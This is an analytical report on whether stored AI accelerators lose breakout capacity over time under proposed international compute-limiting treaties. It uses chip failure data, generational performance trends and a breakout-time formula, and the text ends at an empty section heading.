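# How Obsolescence Affects the Breakout Capacity of Stored AI Chips

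## Stored AI chips, latent capacity and breakout time

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors designed for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Under some of these drafts, large numbers of chips could sit unused for years, either switched off or disconnected from the equipment that lets them work together. A government that abandoned the agreement could start using them again, so people who design such agreements need to know whether this danger declines as the chips age.

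### Why a large training run needs thousands of chips

Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model, its parameters, until the model does its task well. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and the speed of a chip in operations per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. People often describe a mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

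A handful of such chips would take years to train a modern model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculated that 16 H100s at half their peak speed would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years for 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24. Developers train faster by using more chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that OpenAI needed roughly 25,000 GPUs to train GPT-4. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing resources used to train frontier AI have doubled about every six months for a decade.

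Each chip in such a run handles part of the data or part of the model, and the chips must keep exchanging corrections to the parameters, called gradients. A training cluster therefore needs a very fast network, along with enough power and cooling to run all the chips at once. Inference, the running of a finished model, needs much less traffic between chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested that inspectors could use this difference by leaving fast links inside groups of, say, 128 chips and allowing only a slow connection to the outside, with enough bandwidth for text but too little for gradients. Scher and Thiergart also noted that this could fail because engineers keep getting better at distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, and several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might complete a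 large run together.

A separation regime is any arrangement that keeps AI chips sealed, idle or apart from the parts they need, so that nobody can train a large model on them without first reassembling a cluster. Latent capacity is the training the chips could do once back in service. Depending on the arrangement, the chips may sit unused in a sealed warehouse or serve users continuously over a low-bandwidth connection.

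### Idle chips in the proposed agreements

The most detailed design comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Article IV bans any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The ceiling is slightly below the training computation of some near-frontier models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, and by the drafters' count 50 to 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. The drafters wanted a margin because better methods let the same computation produce a more capable model each year.

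Inspectors need to know where the chips are to enforce a limit on computation. Article V gives each country 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) and to gather these clusters in sites open to inspection. Large data centres may stay where they are and keep their private owners. Article VII sets out how inspectors check what the chips are doing, using people on site, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and re-runs of declared work.

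Under the third paragraph of that article, if the coalition's technical body judges that these methods cannot rule out prohibited training, the owner must power the hardware off, and inspectors must continually confirm that it stays off. The paragraph does not require anyone to dismantle the machines. A data hall shut down this way could keep every chip and cable in place, and might need little more than electricity and testing to return to service.

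The drafters would rather have chips run old models under supervision than sit idle, so the paragraph is a fallback, though it could still apply for a long time. Today's chips are not secure enough for trustworthy remote monitoring, and Scher and colleagues, relying on an earlier estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues, expect the necessary mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop. Fitting them to chips that inspectors already track might take one or two years more. If continuous on-site inspection proved unworkable in the meantime, chips could sit idle for roughly three to seven years, long enough for ageing to matter.

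Other proposals vary in how much they rely on keeping chips idle. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Five include limits on the links between chips, but only the draft by Scher and colleagues gathers the chips into monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten adopt that draft's power-off rule as the fallback in their own analysis, and they expect that cutting power to a whole site would still be reliable if monitoring failed. They assessed technical feasibility, not politics. They also cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so even a partial shutdown could idle a very large number of chips.

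*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), from the same institute as the draft treaty, describes two more plans. In the "Last-minute Wake-up", governments act only after serious harm, then either shut chips off completely or permit some verified work. The "Chip Production Moratorium" would stop the manufacture of new AI chips everywhere. Barnett et al. think that controls on existing chips would help the moratorium but may not be necessary. A moratorium would greatly change how ageing affects stored chips, because there would be no newer chips for them to fall behind.

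### Breakout time, from uranium to computation

The usual measure of this kind of danger, breakout time, comes from nuclear diplomacy. Ernest Moniz, who helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as US energy secretary, describes it as the time Iran would need to produce enough nuclear material for its first bomb in an all-out effort. The estimate depended on how much uranium Iran had, how far it had already enriched that uranium, and how many centrifuges of which type it could run. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that a bomb needs. Breakout time was estimated at a couple of months before the talks, and the deal aimed to extend it to a year or more.

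A breakout time of a year mattered because it gave other countries time to respond. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* explains that inspections had to detect a breakout promptly and a mechanism for punishing Iran had to be ready. Other countries need both monitoring and enough time to act after detecting a breakout.

Part of the one-year breakout time under the Iran nuclear deal came from separating surplus centrifuges from the pipework that joined them. Iran agreed to cut its centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to 6,100 and to store the surplus machines and related equipment under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Iran also had to dismantle the pipework, which the agency was to keep under surveillance, according to *Overview of the Iran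 Deal* from Senator Manchin's office. This is about the closest historical precedent for a separation regime for AI chips. The Arms Control Association (2021), a Washington advocacy group, put breakout time at more than 12 months under the deal and at three to four months by December 2020, after the United States had left the agreement and Iran had stopped keeping to its limits.

Two features of the nuclear estimate carry over to AI. First, it covers only the time needed to produce the material for a weapon, not the time needed to design and build one, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* points out. Second, a head start shortens it sharply. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*, enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade.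 Existing AI models offer a comparable head start because a developer can continue training a finished model instead of beginning again. The draft treaty therefore sets a lower ceiling, 10^23 FLOP, for further training of models that predate it.

For AI, breakout time runs from the decision to break the agreement to the completion of a prohibited model. The agreement prohibits any model above 10^24 FLOP, but Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous one. They also concede that keeping the chips shortens breakout time. If countries decommissioned both the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters accept the shorter breakout time because they trust tracking and enforcement, and because the world would otherwise lose the use of the AI it already has.

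### What an old chip loses

If stored chips steadily lose their usefulness, that trade looks better every year. Separation would matter less the longer it lasts, a stockpile's breakout capacity would shrink without intervention, and governments could guard the oldest chips less closely. No published study appears to have followed accelerators through years in storage, so any test of whether stored chips fall behind has to reason from evidence about chips in use.

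Two remarks in the draft treaty's commentary seem to conflict on how much old chips matter. Scher and colleagues worry less about sales of chips than about sales of chip-making equipment, because the life of an AI chip is typically "only a few years". Elsewhere, they answer the objection that new production will soon far exceed today's stock by arguing that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Both remarks can be right, because a chip's commercial life can end when it breaks or when its owner buys something better, and only a breakdown makes it unusable in a future breakout.

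That ambiguity runs through the whole claim, which can mix up three kinds of loss.

**Chips that stop working.** If a tenth of a stockpile has physically failed, a tenth of its latent capacity is lost until the chips are repaired or replaced. The surviving fraction is the share of chips that still work after a given number of years. Under Article V of the draft treaty, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until the technical body has certified its destruction.

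Obsolescence in the strict sense lowers a chip's price while the chip works exactly as before. Newer chips do the same work faster or with less electricity, so buyers pay less for old ones. This hurts a company that hoped to rent out or sell its chips, but it may not matter to a government that already owns them and wants one forbidden model. That government still has to pay for power and staff, whatever the chips would earn on the market.

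As factories produce new chips, stored chips make up a smaller share of the world's AI computing power, called their stock share. This matters if the danger lies in getting ahead of rivals who have far more computing power, but it does not slow a run of fixed size.

The last two losses also depend on how the agreement affects the chip industry. Article VIII of the draft treaty prohibits research into faster or more efficient AI chips, and Article VI lets the coalition cap yearly production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth. The stored chips would then fall behind slowly, if at all, which weakens the argument from obsolescence because it assumes a rapidly advancing industry.

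### A formula for breakout time

A short formula keeps the three losses apart:

T = R + C / (N × P × u × s)

T is breakout time, and R is reassembly time, the part of T spent unsealing, connecting, powering and testing the chips. The fraction is the training time, which is the computation the model needs divided by the speed the surviving chips actually achieve.

| Term | Meaning | Effect of years in storage |
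|---|---|---|
| R | Reassembly time | Uncertain: missing parts and departed staff lengthen it, preparation shortens it |
| C | Computation the prohibited model needs, in FLOP | Constant for a fixed legal limit; falls for a fixed level of ability as methods improve |
| N | Number of stored chips | Constant unless somebody adds, removes or destroys chips |
| P | Peak speed of each chip, in FLOP/s | Constant |
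| u | Share of peak speed achieved in training | Roughly constant; lower if the rebuilt network is poor |
| s | Surviving fraction | Falls |

Price and stock share can affect breakout time only indirectly. A rival's much larger stock might persuade a government that breaking out is pointless, or raise the compute C at which a model counts as dangerous, but neither effect would make the stored chips slower.

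P and C must use the same number format. Otherwise the calculated training time will be off by about a factor of two, because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The two-year figure for 16 chips assumes 8-bit arithmetic.

The formula can also overstate breakout time, because it assumes that training starts only when the last chip is ready, whereas a determined government might begin with the first few thousand and add the rest as they came online. But it leaves out experiments and failed runs, which take time and computation in real projects, so it can also give too short an estimate.

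The formula still shows when ageing matters. When the stockpile is very large, the fraction is small, so T is nearly all reassembly time and losing some chips barely changes it. Halving s doubles the training time, which adds much more to T when the stockpile is small and the fraction is large. If R, N, P and u stay constant, breakout time lengthens only if s falls by a larger proportion than C, the computation needed to train a dangerous model. If C falls by a larger proportion, breakout time shortens and the stockpile becomes more dangerous with age, even as its chips fail.

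## How chips age when they are switched off

In the breakout formula, ageing reduces the surviving fraction, s. A switched-off chip should wear far more slowly than a running one, because most causes of accelerator failure require current, heat or moving parts. Some damage still occurs without power, and a data hall left unpowered for years takes work to restart.

### What stops when the power goes off

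A modern data-centre GPU gives off 700 watts or more of heat. The silicon, the package under it and the circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm, so every change in load strains the joints between them. Jon Peddie, who heads a graphics research firm, argues in GIXtools' *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?* that this makes switching a chip on and off more harmful than running it steadily. A stored chip's temperature changes only with the weather and during any test runs that the agreement allows.

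Electromigration also stops. In this process, which heat speeds up, current slowly pushes metal atoms along a chip's wiring until a wire thins and breaks.

The evidence on memory faults is mixed. Accelerators keep their working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) found that HBM caused 155 of 678 interruptions, more than any other component, when Meta trained a model on about 32,000 GPUs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan et al., 2025) found almost the reverse on Delta, a research computer in Illinois with 1,168 GPUs, where memory went more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU. The two studies covered different chips and counted different events. The Meta study counted stopped jobs, while the Delta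 study counted logged errors that the memory could not correct by itself. A chip makes no memory errors while it is switched off, but a weak memory cell will still be weak when the chip is restarted.

The bearings in fans and pumps wear out, and power supplies age with heat. These parts also stop running when the machine is off, and a technician can replace them without touching the chip. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes only three of 419 unexpected stops to power supplies.

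### What carries on in storage

Moisture is the main worry. According to I-Connect007's *Long-Term Storage of Electronic Components and Compositions*, metals start to oxidise once relative humidity passes a critical level, somewhere between 40 and 70 per cent depending on the metal. A server has many plugged contacts where a film of oxide can interrupt a signal. Unplugging and reconnecting the connector often fixes this, but somebody has to find the bad contact first. Cutting power to a whole site, which inspectors can verify easily, also switches off the equipment that keeps the air dry.

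Several smaller parts deteriorate at their own rates. Aluminium electrolytic capacitors, which smooth the voltage in power supplies, depend on a thin oxide layer that weakens over years without voltage. They can overheat if full power returns suddenly, so technicians raise the voltage gradually. Coolant left in a liquid-cooled rack can corrode the narrow copper channels or feed bacteria that block them. The small battery that powers each server's clock runs flat after some years, so the machine may start with the wrong date and default settings. Flash memory stores firmware as trapped electric charge, which leaks away slowly, so the owner may need to reload the firmware from a copy. Most of these failures do not damage the accelerator itself.

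The closest evidence on idle GPUs comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs. In late 2015, about three years into its life, GPUs began to fail in large numbers. A resistor on their boards had no protection against sulphur, and silver sulphide formed on it until the circuit broke. The only fix was to replace the module. Wang, Oral and colleagues report in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that even idle GPUs could fail this way, because a current through the resistor was enough. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports that heat and heavy use raised the risk.

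A GPU with no power at all would probably avoid the corrosion that may affect chips on standby. If so, the form of a separation regime makes a considerable difference to how long chips last. Chips that serve users over a slow connection keep ageing like any others, while chips under the draft treaty's power-off rule should last longest.

Manufacturers have studied unpowered storage, but only for single components. In *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*, Smith, Lange and colleagues (2021) examined 56 batches of chips that had sat in Texas Instruments warehouses for 10 to 21 years, at under 30°C and 80 per cent humidity. They test-soldered 483 chips, including samples from every batch, and none failed. They also found no mechanism by which storage would harm a chip's electrical performance. Allegro MicroSystems reached a similar result for up to ten years' storage, according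 to Rochester Electronics' *The Effects of Long Term Storage on Solderability of Semiconductor Components*. In an earlier Texas Instruments report, *Component Reliability After Long Term Storage* (2008), Madsen complained that the industry was recycling large numbers of devices merely because they had spent two years on a shelf.

These companies sell chips and gain from showing that old stock is good. A larger problem is that the chips they tested are very different from AI accelerators. The Texas Instruments parts had between 3 and 104 pins, and many did simple jobs such as regulating voltage. An accelerator package has thousands of connections and shares its board with hundreds of other parts. The studies focus on soldering, which hardly matters for a module that was soldered at the factory. The storage guideline from JEDEC, the industry's standards body, likewise covers wafers, bare dice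 and single devices, not assembled modules. Texas Instruments' *Datecode Selectivity & Shelf Life of Hermetic Packages* rules out any built-in process that degrades an unpowered chip, but only for chips in airtight packages, which AI accelerators do not have.

The apparent lack of data on complete accelerators stored for years is unsurprising, because Nvidia only began making the A100, the H100's predecessor, in 2020, and owners have had strong reasons to keep such chips in use.

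### What operators count as a failure

There are many failure figures for running fleets, but few of them count dead chips. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) reports that 0.08 per cent of Google's TPUv4 machines, which hold four chips each, fail on an average day. The team that trained BLOOM, an open language model, had one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance's fault-detection system, ByteRobust, logged 38,236 "explicit" failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, but the cluster still spent 97 per cent of its time on useful training.

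Converted to one unit, events per 100 chips per year, the figures range from 7 to about 1,600.

| Fleet | Period | What the operator counted | Events per 100 chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUv4 machines (Zu and colleagues) | Two years | Failed machines | 7 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | One recurring job | Interruptions to training | 10, at eight GPUs per server |
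| Meta, 16,384 H100s (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 54 days | Unexpected interruptions to training | 17 |
| BLOOM, 384 GPUs (*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*) | One training run | GPU failures | 14 to 27 |
| 504 B200s (*From Detection to Recovery*) | 55 days | Failures of any part of the cluster | 22 |
| ByteDance, 9,600 GPUs (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*) | Three months | Faults that software detected | about 1,600 |

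ByteDance's figure works out to sixteen failures per chip per year, so a failure of that kind does not end a chip's life. Many GPU errors clear after a reset or a reboot. On Delta, one such error took a server out of service for 23 hours before it returned to use.

Meta's engineers attributed 148 of the 419 interruptions in Llama 3's training to faulty GPUs and 72 to HBM. Scaled up to a full year, those 220 interruptions equal about 9 per cent of the chips, a figure that has since been quoted as an annual failure rate. It counts every interruption as the permanent failure of a different chip, which is surely too pessimistic. In Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs, seven servers caused 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers. The same calculation for that job gives roughly 3 per cent a year, again at eight GPUs per server. Salpekar and colleagues credit much of the fall in GPU faults to earlier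 fixes and to removing faulty GPUs quickly, so the weakest chips may already be gone from a stock that goes into storage after a year or two of use.

Data from the Titan supercomputer come closer to giving a yearly failure rate. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) tracked the machine's GPUs using survival analysis, a method from medical research. The software engineer Sean Goedecke read the survival rates off the paper's chart in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. Over 95 per cent of GPUs in the best-cooled part of each cabinet survived three years. Over 90 per cent of those nearest the cold air survived six years, as did over 60 per cent of those highest up. That is a loss of somewhere between 2 and 8 per cent a year, including failures caused by the defective resistor.

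### The Google architect's estimate

A much shorter estimate has circulated since 2024, when Shilov reported in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* that a GPU at the usual 60 to 70 per cent utilisation would last one to two years, or three at most. The claim came from an unnamed generative-AI architect at Google, through a post by an investor who writes as Tech Fund. Shilov could not verify the architect's identity but found the claim plausible given how much heat the chips produce. He also calculated the 9 per cent figure from the Llama 3 interruptions, and noted that Meta's experience looked rather favourable by comparison.

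Goedecke suspects that the quotation came from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews and so rewards confident answers. He also points out that the architect said "I think", which is odd for a figure that Google could look up. Google disputed the comments. In February 2026, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud division said it had never retired an A100 server, and Google has claimed to run eight-year-old TPUs at full load. Goedecke concedes that a large reserve of unused A100s could explain Amazon's record. Neither company has published the underlying counts.

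The architect never said what ends a GPU's "lifespan". If the word means the time until an owner prefers a newer chip, three years could be about right, but it would have no bearing on s. If it means the time until the chip physically fails, every GPU in Titan should have been dead by about 2016, which did not happen. Titan's GPUs drew much less power than an H100, though, so this comparison does not settle the question for current chips. The architect was also describing chips under heavy load and thought that lighter use would make them last longer, so even a correct estimate would be a poor guide to how long chips last in a sealed warehouse.

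### A yearly loss for stored chips

The best-placed GPUs in the Titan supercomputer failed at a little under 2 per cent a year while running hot, and dry, unpowered chips should fail more slowly. The component studies suggest a loss near zero, but a complete module has many more parts that can fail. It seems reasonable to assume that 0.5 to 3 per cent of stored modules fail beyond repair each year, with 1 per cent as the best single guess. The upper end would fit a damp hall or a rack shut down with coolant still in it. This estimate is a judgement and is not based on measurements of stored accelerators.

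| Yearly loss | Working after 3 years | After 7 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent (dry, well kept) | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 1 per cent (best guess) | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| 3 per cent (poorly kept) | 91% | 81% | 74% |
| 9 per cent (running, if every Llama 3 GPU or HBM fault killed a chip) | 75% | 52% | 39% |

Chips might sit idle for about three to seven years while engineers develop better monitoring. The best guess is that seven years of storage would lengthen the training part of breakout time by about 7 per cent. Ten years at the worst ageing rate for stored chips would lengthen it by 36 per cent, which a defector would notice but could plan around.

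Averages like these assume that chips fail independently, but most of Titan's failures came from one type of resistor, in boards of the same design, within about eighteen months. A stockpile made up largely of one model could have a similar hidden defect and lose far more than 3 per cent of its chips in a bad year. An agreement cannot count on such a defect, and the owner may discover it before anyone else does.

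Nuclear weapons age more predictably in storage than chips do. Many warheads use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen with a half-life of about 12.3 years, to boost the explosion. A stored warhead loses roughly 5.5 per cent of its tritium every year, whatever the storage conditions. Its owner must keep replacing the gas, which takes a reactor or an existing reserve, so cutting off the supply would slowly weaken the arsenal. A stored AI chip needs no such supply, and no physical process sets a date by which it must fail.

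### Bringing the chips back

Storage problems that do not destroy chips still add to reassembly time, R. Staff must restore power and cooling, flush the pipes, replace clock batteries, reload firmware and push loose connectors back in. A stockpile of 100,000 chips fills 12,500 eight-chip servers. At half an hour of work per server, 40 people would need about four working weeks. A government in a hurry could assign 400 people and finish in about two working days.

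The owner must next test the machines. Google's software checks every TPU machine before a job starts and moves the job elsewhere if one fails. Such checks can run on thousands of servers at once, so a large stockpile need not take much longer to test than a small one. Chips that return wrong answers without reporting an error are much harder to detect. Salpekar and colleagues describe a case in which 32 of a model's 2 trillion parameters suddenly jumped in value, and tracking down faults of this type took between several hours and several days. They look for such faults by repeatedly running an identical short training job on one server and comparing the results. A careful owner would run this test on every machine taken out of storage, because a faulty chip can spoil a model long before anyone notices.

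The owner of a stockpile can repair some servers that contain dead chips by taking working chips from others, though this takes more labour. If 5 per cent of chips have died at random, about a third of eight-chip servers contain at least one dead chip. The owner could start training on the other two-thirds immediately. Consolidating the working chips from the damaged servers would take at most 5,000 swaps for a stockpile of 100,000 chips. If each swap took an hour, fifty technicians could finish in ten 10-hour days. Under a ban on chip production, damaged servers might be the only source of replacements, and each swap would carry some risk of breaking a working module.

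Faults that the tests miss then disrupt large training runs. In ordinary synchronous training, one failed GPU stops the whole job. Meta lost only 3 to 5 per cent of its training time to such failures at 32,000 GPUs. At 100,000, Salpekar and colleagues estimated a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute recovery from each, leaving 44 per cent of the time for training. Their new method, which lets unaffected groups of GPUs carry on, raised that share to 80 per cent. If chips fresh from storage failed three times as often for the first few weeks, a 32,000-GPU run might lose 9 to 15 per cent of its time, assuming each stop lost as much time as before. This would lower u, the share of peak speed achieved, in the breakout formula. Spare machines can also cover for failed ones. Cui and colleagues projected that large systems need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to cover GPU failures even when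 the chips have not been stored.

Software can cause the longest delay if nobody has prepared for it. Chip makers eventually drop support for old chips from new versions of their drivers and programming libraries, so a training program written in 2033 may not run on a chip from 2026. Adapting it could take skilled programmers weeks or months, and the people who knew the old cluster may have left. An owner who saved the original drivers, firmware and training code can avoid most of that work by running the old programs. Sealing the chips does not prevent the owner from keeping these files.

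## How far each new chip generation moves ahead

Most chips should still work after storage, and run as fast as they did when they were sealed. Meanwhile, unless the agreement stops them, Nvidia and its rivals release faster chips about every two years. People who call an old chip worthless usually mean that it has fallen behind newer ones, and the makers' specifications show how far.

### Four generations on paper

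Nvidia's leading data-centre GPUs since 2020 are the A100, the H100, the B200 (from the Blackwell generation) and Rubin, which the company was bringing into full production in 2026. Their advertised speeds depend on the number format, and Nvidia often quotes speeds "with sparsity", which assume that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. For example, Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but the chip reaches only half that speed on ordinary, dense data. Training mostly uses dense data, so the table gives dense speeds.

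| | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shipped | June 2020 | Late 2022 | Late 2024 | 2026 |
| 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit floating-point speed (trillion FLOP/s) | None | 1,979 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 180 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 19 to 22 |
| Speed of direct links to other GPUs (TB per second) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 to 3.6 |
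| Maximum power | 400 W | 700 W | 1,000 W | About 1,800 W (unofficial) |

The A100 column describes the larger of the two versions in Nvidia's (2021) datasheet; the other has 40 GB of memory. The B200's power limit comes from Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*, a carbon-footprint document. Nvidia marks its Rubin figures as preliminary. Rubin's bandwidths are given as ranges because Nvidia quotes lower figures for its 72-GPU rack than for its eight-GPU server. Nvidia lists no power draw for a single Rubin chip, so the 1,800 watts are early guidance from 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* and could be well off.

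In 16-bit arithmetic, each new generation brings a smaller speedup than the last. The H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100, the B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100, and Rubin is 1.8 times as fast as the B200. In 8-bit arithmetic, though, Rubin is 3.9 times as fast as the B200. Much of the recent improvement has been in lower-precision arithmetic, so how far a stored chip falls behind depends a good deal on whether developers can train the newest models at lower precision.

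### Speed per dollar and per watt

The best figures on the wider market come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI added up the peak speed of the AI chips sold, covering 24 types, and divided it by what buyers paid in constant dollars. It multiplied each chip's speed by the length of the numbers the chip handles, so that using shorter numbers would not by itself raise the result. Speed per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 per cent, and so doubled every 1.7 years.

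Speed per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. A longer comparison gives the same average. Nvidia's GB300, a later Blackwell product, costs about 5.5 times the P100's 2016 launch price but has roughly 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, which is growth of 49 per cent a year over nine years.

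Epoch AI warns that these figures are all based on peak speeds, which real workloads rarely reach. The data also lists Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, with no retail margin, so the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

Energy efficiency has grown a little more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement at roughly 40 per cent a year. Nvidia's flagships have improved more slowly in 16-bit arithmetic, from 0.78 trillion FLOP/s per watt for the A100 to 2.25 trillion for the B200, or about 27 per cent a year. If the B200 does the same job in 8-bit arithmetic and the A100 in 16-bit, the rate is 48 per cent.

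At the rates of improvement Epoch AI measured, a new chip would do about 10 times as much computation per watt as one put into storage seven years earlier, and about 16 times as much per dollar. These figures assume that chips keep improving at the same rate, which the draft treaty's ban on research into faster chips is meant to prevent. The stored chip itself would be unchanged, so a buyer would get these gains only by buying new chips.

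### The same computing power from old chips and new

A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, running at half that speed, would reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours and complete a run a hundred times larger in 23 days. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is about that size. In a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Ben Cottier estimated that it has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger has about 105,000.

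The number of chips is 10^20 divided by the speed of one chip, and multiplying by the maximum power of each gives the megawatts.

| Chip | Chips needed | Power of the chips alone | Power of the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 320,500 | 128 MW | About 256 MW |
| H100 | 101,000 | 71 MW | About 141 MW |
| B200 | 44,400 | 44 MW | About 89 MW |
| Rubin | 25,000 | About 45 MW (unofficial) | About 63 MW |

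The last column matters more to anyone who has to supply the electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, because the other server parts, the network and the cooling need power too. The first three rows use that rule, which fits Nvidia's eight-GPU B200 server. That server draws up to 14.3 kW, of which the GPUs account for 8 kW. The Rubin figure comes from Nvidia's plan for a 100 MW site with 40,000 GPUs, or 2.5 kW per GPU in total, so it may make the newest chip look better than it is.

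Most buyers of Blackwell chips get them in 72-GPU racks called GB200 NVL72, in which each GPU is about 10 per cent faster than a standalone B200. That brings the count down to 40,000 GPUs. Using fewer GPUs does not save power, because each pair shares a module with a CPU, and the module draws 2.7 kW, according to the computer seller Exxact. The 20,000 modules alone would need 54 MW.

The A100 falls further behind when newer chips use 8-bit arithmetic. To reach 10^20 FLOP/s in that format, H100s would need 35 MW for the chips alone, B200s 22 MW and Rubin chips about 10 MW. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so A100s would still need 128 MW to do the same work in 16-bit numbers.

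### What the gap costs a government that owns old chips

For a government that already owns a warehouse full of A100s, the remaining costs are electricity, space, cooling, cables and labour.

Electricity costs little compared with new chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP at half of peak speed would use about 142,000 megawatt-hours on the A100 site and 49,000 on the B200 site. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, the old chips would cost $11.4 million to power and the new ones $4 million. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that a B200 would sell for $30,000 to $40,000, according to Epoch AI, so buying 44,400 of them would cost at least $1.3 billion. The government would have to repeat the run about 180 times before the saving on electricity paid for the new chips. The calculation is different for a cloud company that runs its chips all year for paying customers, and that affects what old chips can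 earn.

Getting enough power to the site is harder than paying for it. Suppose the government can find only 50 MW, half of which reaches the chips. It could finish the 10^26 FLOP run in 119 days with 62,500 A100s, 66 days with 35,700 H100s or 41 days with 25,000 B200s. N in the breakout formula should then be the number of chips the owner can power, which may be far smaller than the number in the warehouse. Any chips beyond that number would be useful only as replacements. Old chips lengthen breakout time considerably in this case, but the delay does not grow with the years they spend in storage.

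Space and labour grow with the number of servers. At eight GPUs each, 320,500 A100s fill about 40,000 servers, while the B200s fill 5,600. If two A100 servers share a rack and each rack takes up 2.5 square metres including aisle space, the old cluster covers 50,000 square metres, about seven football pitches. A team of 400 people spending half an hour on each server would need more than six working days to return the old machines to service, compared with less than one for the new ones. Staff would also have to connect and test about seven times as many network links, and a larger network needs more layers of switches.

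Using more chips also makes failures more frequent. At the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues estimated for 100,000 GPUs, a job on 320,500 A100s would fail every five or six minutes. Each recovery takes about ten minutes, so an ordinary synchronous job would make almost no progress. A job on 44,400 B200s would fail about every 40 minutes. A100s run cooler and may fail less often than the GPUs in that estimate, and fault-tolerant training would recover some of the lost time. The owner could also leave some chips switched off and accept a longer run.

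A large power draw also makes a secret site easier to find. Epoch AI compares a gigawatt to the demand of roughly a million American homes, so the 256 MW A100 site would use about as much electricity as a quarter of a million homes. It would also need substations and large cooling plant. How much the site stands out depends on what else the country is building. The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and if that continued, a 256 MW site would attract little notice for its size alone. It would stand out much more in a country that had shut down its large AI data centres. Blending in with other large sites would not help a government hide chips that stay in a declared hall, where inspectors would already be measuring the power.

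### Where old chips fall further behind

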